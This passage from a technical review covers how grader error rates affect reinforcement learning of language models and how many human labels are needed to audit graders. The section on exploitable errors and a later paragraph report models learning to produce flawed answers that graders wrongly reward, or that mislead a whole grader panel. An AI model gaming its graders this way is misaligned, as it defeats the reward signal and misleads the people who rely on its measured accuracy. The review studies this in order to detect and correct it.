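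The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, which follows from the equation. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 if all are false positives. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast at the start if the errors are all false negatives.

According to the theory, random errors with positive J slow learning but don't lower the final accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped while accuracy was still rising. The prediction changes if the algorithm penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, as many do. Training then settles where reward and penalty balance, and a lower J lowers the final accuracy.

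Other experiments fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment, random rewards, with J = 0, raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. The result depends on what the model has already learned and on the training algorithm, as well as on the reward signal that J describes.

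### Correcting rewards with estimated error rates

A user who knows the error rates can apply the pass-rate correction to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward + specificity − 1) / J.

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. With sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, a reward of 1 becomes 1.17 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.50. With sensitivity 0.55 and specificity 0.50, J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is only 0.05, and the two rewards become +10 and −10. The averages are still right, but individual rewards are so noisy that the model needs far more answers to learn from them.

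When J is near 0, a small error in the estimates can also reverse the sign of the corrected rewards. If the user estimates the sensitivity as 0.48 instead of 0.55, the estimated J is −0.02, and the formula turns a reward of 1 into −25 and a reward of 0 into +25. Even with 500 labelled correct answers and 500 labelled incorrect ones, the estimate of J would be negative in about 6% of samples.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more stable correction that uses only the false negative rate. In one study, the researchers sent about a tenth of the answers a rule-based grader had rejected to a small language model, and estimated the rate from its verdicts during training. When the rule's errors depended on the format of the answer, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when wrong reference answers matched mistakes the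 model itself tended to make, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates, because an average error rate can't correct mistakes that depend on what the answer says.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. The worst results come from false positives that follow a pattern, because a model can learn to produce that pattern and collect the reward without solving the problem.

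An average error rate misses this. Suppose, for example, that a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of ordinary incorrect ones, but always accepts incorrect answers with a certain flaw. If one incorrect answer in a thousand has the flaw, the measured J is 0.90, the same as without it. Training then makes flawed answers more common, because they always earn the reward and correct answers earn it only 95% of the time. When half of the incorrect answers have the flaw, J is 0.43, and when all of them do, it is −0.05.

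Controlled experiments on arithmetic show this effect. The trained model solved 85.6% of the problems when the grading had no errors. With one exploitable error, it ended up solving 0.6%, and with another, it leveled off at 64.3%. A third error, which produced a reward only half the time, did no such harm because the model gained too little from it. The damage was greater when the model produced the exploitable pattern more often at the start and when that pattern earned more extra reward.

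Errors that follow a pattern but can't be exploited do less harm. Incomplete tests for short programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. Wrong reference answers based on the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

These comparisons are limited because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and several important results come from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects across studies, not their size. The review also notes that nobody has tried CARE, or the weighted votes that Kohli tested on nine judges, as a training reward. The gains from weighting in earlier experiments may therefore not carry over to training, where the model adapts to the graders.

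### Why estimates go stale

Error rates describe a grader's performance on a particular set of answers, and training changes those answers. A grader's J can therefore fall even if the model doesn't exploit any flaw. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and half of its incorrect answers contain obvious mistakes and half contain subtle ones. If a grader has sensitivity 0.90 and rejects 95% of the answers with obvious mistakes and 40% of those with subtle ones, its specificity is 0.675 and its J is 0.575.

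Training then removes all the obvious mistakes, which raises the model's accuracy to 70%. The grader's specificity falls to 0.40 and its J to 0.30, so the learning signal is about half as strong as before. Correcting with the old error rates would also overstate the progress. The grader now accepts 81% of answers, which the old rates would convert to an estimated accuracy of 84%, a gain of 44 points when the true gain is 30.

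Some evidence for such changes comes from comparing different models. Gupta and Joshi report that the specificity of a grader without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. The same grader rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, so its sensitivity also depends on the difficulty of the questions. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar change during training as a hypothesis for graders that compare answers with a reference.

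Other studies followed a grader during training. In one, a model's own majority vote supplied the rewards, and the accuracy of those rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another, judges scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly awarded credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. The false positives from the incomplete program tests did not increase over 800 steps either. How much the error rates change therefore depends on the grader and the task.

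Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to vary over time, in which case the value of J at each moment sets the direction of learning. They kept the rates fixed in their experiments and left changing rates to future work. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

Re-estimating the graders' accuracies from how often they agree would take fewer resources, but it can fail if the model learns to produce answers that mislead the whole panel. The graders will then agree more often, and their estimated accuracies can rise while their true accuracies fall.

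## How many labels to collect, and on which items

Labels can be used to detect a panel that has drifted in this way, because they don't depend on how the graders vote. They can also be used to settle some questions that can't be settled from votes alone, and a few labels are often enough.

Deciding which of the two mirror-image solutions is right requires the fewest labels. Suppose the votes imply that a grader is either 90% or 10% accurate. A user who labels five answers and checks whether the grader was right on most of them will pick the wrong solution less than 1% of the time. If the grader is either 70% or 30% accurate, the risk of picking the wrong one is 16% with five labels and under 2% with 25.

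Labels also estimate the class balance efficiently. Labelling 17 randomly chosen answers gives about as precise an estimate as the votes of three graders with 70% accuracy on 1,000 unlabelled answers.

Finally, labels can show whether the graders' shared factor is correctness or something else. In the example where every grader judges style, the independence model predicts about one error in 700 unanimously accepted answers, but 30% of them are wrong. A user who checks ten of these answers has a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

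### The precision of a labelled sample

An accuracy p measured on n labelled answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). With 100 labels, this is 4.6 percentage points for a grader that is 70% accurate. The method that uses no labels estimated the accuracy of two such graders at 88% because their errors were correlated. That is almost four standard errors too high, so 100 labels would be enough to detect the mistake.

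If the user finds no errors in n items, a different calculation gives an upper limit of roughly 3 / n on the error rate. This limit is the error rate e at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − e)^n, is 5%.

| Labels | Standard error of an accuracy near 0.70, in points | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.6 | 1.0% |
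| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.3% |

One label on an answer is enough to score every grader's vote on it, so checking 33 graders takes no more labels than checking one. Ranking graders with similar accuracies takes many labels, though. For a difference between accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75 to equal two standard errors, the user needs about 640 labels if the graders err independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 320 are enough, because the shared mistakes cancel out in the comparison.

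Unbalanced classes also increase the number of labels needed. If 20% of answers are correct, a random sample of 100 includes only about 20 correct answers. The standard error is then 6.7 percentage points for a sensitivity of 0.90, compared with 3.4 for a specificity of 0.90.

These figures assume that the labels are right. If the person who writes them is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the grader, a grader that is 90% accurate will appear to be 86% accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for this when the person's error rates are known. The correction fails if the person and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, and the grader would then look more accurate than it is.

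### Unanimous and disputed items

Disputed items usually contain more errors, but labelling only those items would miss some errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) suggest concentrating on disputed items in *Beyond Consensus*, but their own data show this limitation. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and then had all 14 grade the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

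All 14 graders accepted the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback items (26% in the text, 29% in a caption). They also all accepted 58% of the valid ones. Ignoring missing verdicts, roughly 4% of the unanimously accepted items were invalid, compared with about 12% of the rest. A user who labelled only disputed items would find more errors per label, but would never see about a quarter of the invalid items.

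Suppose that a panel is unanimous on 80% of items and wrong on 5% of those, while its majority is wrong on 40% of the disputed items. To estimate the overall error rate, the user can label a random sample from each group and weight each group's error rate by its share of all items. The most efficient design, known as Neyman allocation, divides the labels in proportion to

group's share of items × √(e(1 − e)),

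where e is the group's error rate. This is 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.17 for the unanimous items and 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.10 for the disputed ones, so 64% of the labels should go to the unanimous items. If the user labelled only disputed items, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 88%.

Choi and colleagues tested such designs on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence the model reported and using 200 labels to estimate its accuracy, which was 80.5%. Dividing the labels equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 points, while dividing them in proportion to group size gave 2.46. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the equal division was only as precise as about 75 random labels, because it assigned too many labels to very small groups. Neyman allocation with the true error rates gave an error of 2.41 points,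 only slightly better than proportional allocation.

A user who doesn't know the groups' error rates can estimate them by first labelling ten items in each group. If all ten verdicts in a group are right, its estimated error rate is zero, and it would get no further labels. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half an error and half a correct verdict to the counts, which gives an estimate of 0.5 / 11 = 4.5%. They also keep the first ten labels separate in the final calculation, because pooling them with the later labels can bias the result.

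### Learning weights from a few labels

Users who want better verdicts can learn the graders' weights directly from labels, but this takes many labels. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried it with labels for only 1% of the questions, the method lost 20.1 points on average. Weaver used the same share of labels only to tune its settings. The paper describes these settings as the thresholds in one place and the class balance in another. The table shows success rates in percent with labels for 1% of the questions.

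| Benchmark | Random answer | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 90.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 47.2 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 60.2 | 72.1 | 87.0 |

On MATH500, both sets of learned weights did worse than picking an answer at random. The regression must estimate 33 weights and a constant, and 1% of that benchmark is only five questions. With labels for 20% of the questions, the regression reached 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, close to Weaver's 72.7%. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the regression beat Weaver on MATH500 with labels for only 5% of the questions.

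With very few labels, it is better to use them to correct one or two quantities in a model fitted without labels than to learn every weight. This doesn't correct the model's other errors. For example, correcting the class balance still leaves a correlated pair of graders with too much weight.

### Labelling the output of a few systems

A team that evaluates many systems may already have labels for some older ones. Jain and colleagues use such labels to estimate the accuracy of new systems. They apply the equation behind the pass-rate correction to each pair of system and grader, with g_i as the accuracy of system i.

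The votes alone leave two numbers undetermined, however many systems there are. With 14 systems and 14 graders, there are 196 acceptance rates and only 42 unknowns, but each acceptance rate is a linear function of the system's accuracy, g_i. Shifting or stretching all the g's together, and adjusting the graders' error rates to match, can therefore leave every acceptance rate unchanged. Labels for one system can determine both numbers, because they give its accuracy and every grader's sensitivity and specificity.

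Jain and colleagues' program searches for accuracies and error rates that fit the acceptance rates and stay close to the known values. It penalizes deviations in specificity most heavily, because the graders typically caught less than a quarter of invalid feedback but accepted more than 96% of valid feedback. Without labels, the largest error in a system's estimated accuracy was 15.8 points. With one labelled system, the largest error fell to 2.8 points, matching the best voting rule, which rejects feedback when at least four of the 14 graders reject it. With five labelled systems, it fell to 1.2 points.

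The last figure, an average error of 1.2 points, is less impressive than it looks. Only six systems had labels, so using five left one to test, and the average is over the six possible choices. Guessing that each system is as accurate as the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points. The voting rule's 2.8 points is its largest error on any of the six systems, rather than an average.

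The method also assumes that a grader has the same error rates on every system's output, which was badly wrong for the two models Fiedler compared on biology questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses a judge's error rates in its estimates, but has a version that lets the judge's performance differ across groups of answers.

Labelling all of a system's feedback takes a lot of work. Each system produced roughly 870 to 1,230 pieces, and the experts needed about 200 hours to label the feedback from five systems, or about 25 pieces per hour.

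### Auditing with and without a model grader

Choi and colleagues work out when correcting a grader's pass rate takes fewer labels than estimating a system's accuracy from labels alone. If θ is the system's true accuracy, s the grader's sensitivity, t its specificity and J its Youden index, a standard error of τ requires θ(1 − θ) / τ² labels without the grader. With unlimited grader verdicts, it requires A / τ² labels, where

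A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(t(1 − t))]² / J².

For a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 and a system that is right two thirds of the time, A is 0.346 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.222, so using the grader takes 1.56 times as many labels as doing without it. If the specificity were also 0.90 and half the answers were correct, the grader would reduce the number of labels needed by 44%.

Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of grader and system. Using the grader saved labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 graded Llama-3.1-8B, where labelling without the grader would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but using it took four times as many labels as not using it. A grader that accepted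 all of GPT-5.5's answers would have been right about 80% of the time, so 84% is weak evidence of skill.

The grader's verdicts also cost money. If q is the share of answers that the grader accepts, it lowers the total cost only if

cost of a label / cost of a verdict > [q(1 − q) / J²] / [√(θ(1 − θ)) − √A]².

When half the answers are correct and the grader's errors are symmetric, this threshold is 25 at an accuracy of 0.90 but about 1,500 at 0.86, because a grader that barely saves labels needs a very large number of verdicts to save any. In the six favorable pairs on MMLU-Pro, the break-even price of a human label was $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. An expert who is paid $50 an hour and labels 25 items an hour costs $2 per label, so the grader would pay for itself in four of the six pairs.

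Even this is optimistic, because the formulas assume that the user labels correct and incorrect answers in the best possible ratio and leave out the effort of finding enough of each.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

PPI++ makes better use of the labels by using the judge only to adjust the result from a labelled sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, with unlimited verdicts, the best possible adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. This is equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²).

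For the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, ρ² is 0.38, so each label is worth 1.6 labels used without the judge. With 200 labels, combining them with the judge's verdicts gives a 95% interval of ±5.1 points, compared with ±6.5 from the labels alone and ±8.2 from the correction based on the judge's error rates. That correction does worse because it doesn't use the share of correct answers in the labelled sample.

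The best adjustment never does worse than the labels alone, because it can give a useless judge no weight. In practice, the user has to estimate how much to rely on the judge, and Choi and colleagues caution that this can add substantial uncertainty when there are few labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two such methods on four sets of short texts, and on average both did better than using a small number of expert labels alone. The better of the two methods was also less consistent across data sets.

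Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed. Suppose the system and the judge are each right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects every incorrect answer, but it also rejects an equal number of correct ones. ρ² is then 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than half occurred only when the strongest available models judged much weaker ones.

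When a judge's answers replace correct labels, they can reverse the ranking of systems that are more accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues show this with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge is 80% accurate, and two newer systems get everything right that the judge does plus some other questions, for accuracies of 85% and 90%. The systems agree with the judge when both are right or both are wrong, so they score 95% and 90% respectively. Among systems like these, the more accurate one gets the lower score. Labels are therefore hardest to replace for new systems that may be better than any available judge.

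### Why more unlabelled data may not help

If the independence model is right, unlabelled answers can replace labels at a fixed rate. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which fewer than five unlabelled answers could replace one label. If some graders share errors that the model ignores, replacing a label takes more unlabelled answers as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

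Their proof separates the error into parts. With m graders, d pairs that share errors, and n answers, the limits on the avoidable error are roughly

with labels: m / (2n) + B

without labels: C × m / n + B + K × d / m,

where C and K are constants that depend on the graders. B is the loss from combining the votes as if they were independent, which happens however the user estimates the accuracies. The terms with n in the denominator come from sampling error and shrink as the data grow. The last term is a bias in the estimated accuracies. It doesn't depend on n, so more unlabelled answers make the estimates settle more precisely on the wrong values.

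In the example with one correlated pair, this bias is 18 points for each of the two graders. Seven labels give a typical error of about 17 points, so they are slightly better than an unlimited number of unlabelled answers. If the bias were only 2 points, it would take about 525 labels to do as well.

Taking the median estimate over all groups of three graders can remove the bias when there are more than five graders and each shares errors with at most one other.

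Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on 50,000 film reviews, using simple rules that voted based on positive and negative words. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the original method had an F1 score of 64.8 and the median version 68.1. The table compares the median version with using accuracies estimated from a few labels, and with using a weighted average of the two sets of estimates.

| Labels | Labels only | 40,000 unlabelled reviews | Combined |
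|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 68.1 | 71.0 |

The rules did better with 120 labels than with 40,000 unlabelled reviews. With 80 or more labels, combining the estimates was better than using either alone, though the gain over labels alone shrank to 0.2 points at 400 labels.

The right mixture depends on the bias. If V is the variance of the labelled estimate, U that of the unlabelled one and β the unlabelled estimate's bias, the unlabelled estimate should get a weight of

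V / (V + U + β²).

With 100 labels, plentiful unlabelled data and a true accuracy of 70%, the best weight on the label-free estimate is 84% if its bias is 2 points and 6% if its bias is 18 points. The user doesn't know the bias, but a large gap between the label-free estimate and the one from labels is evidence of bias. Chen and colleagues set the weight from the data, so that the labels count for more when the two estimates are far apart.
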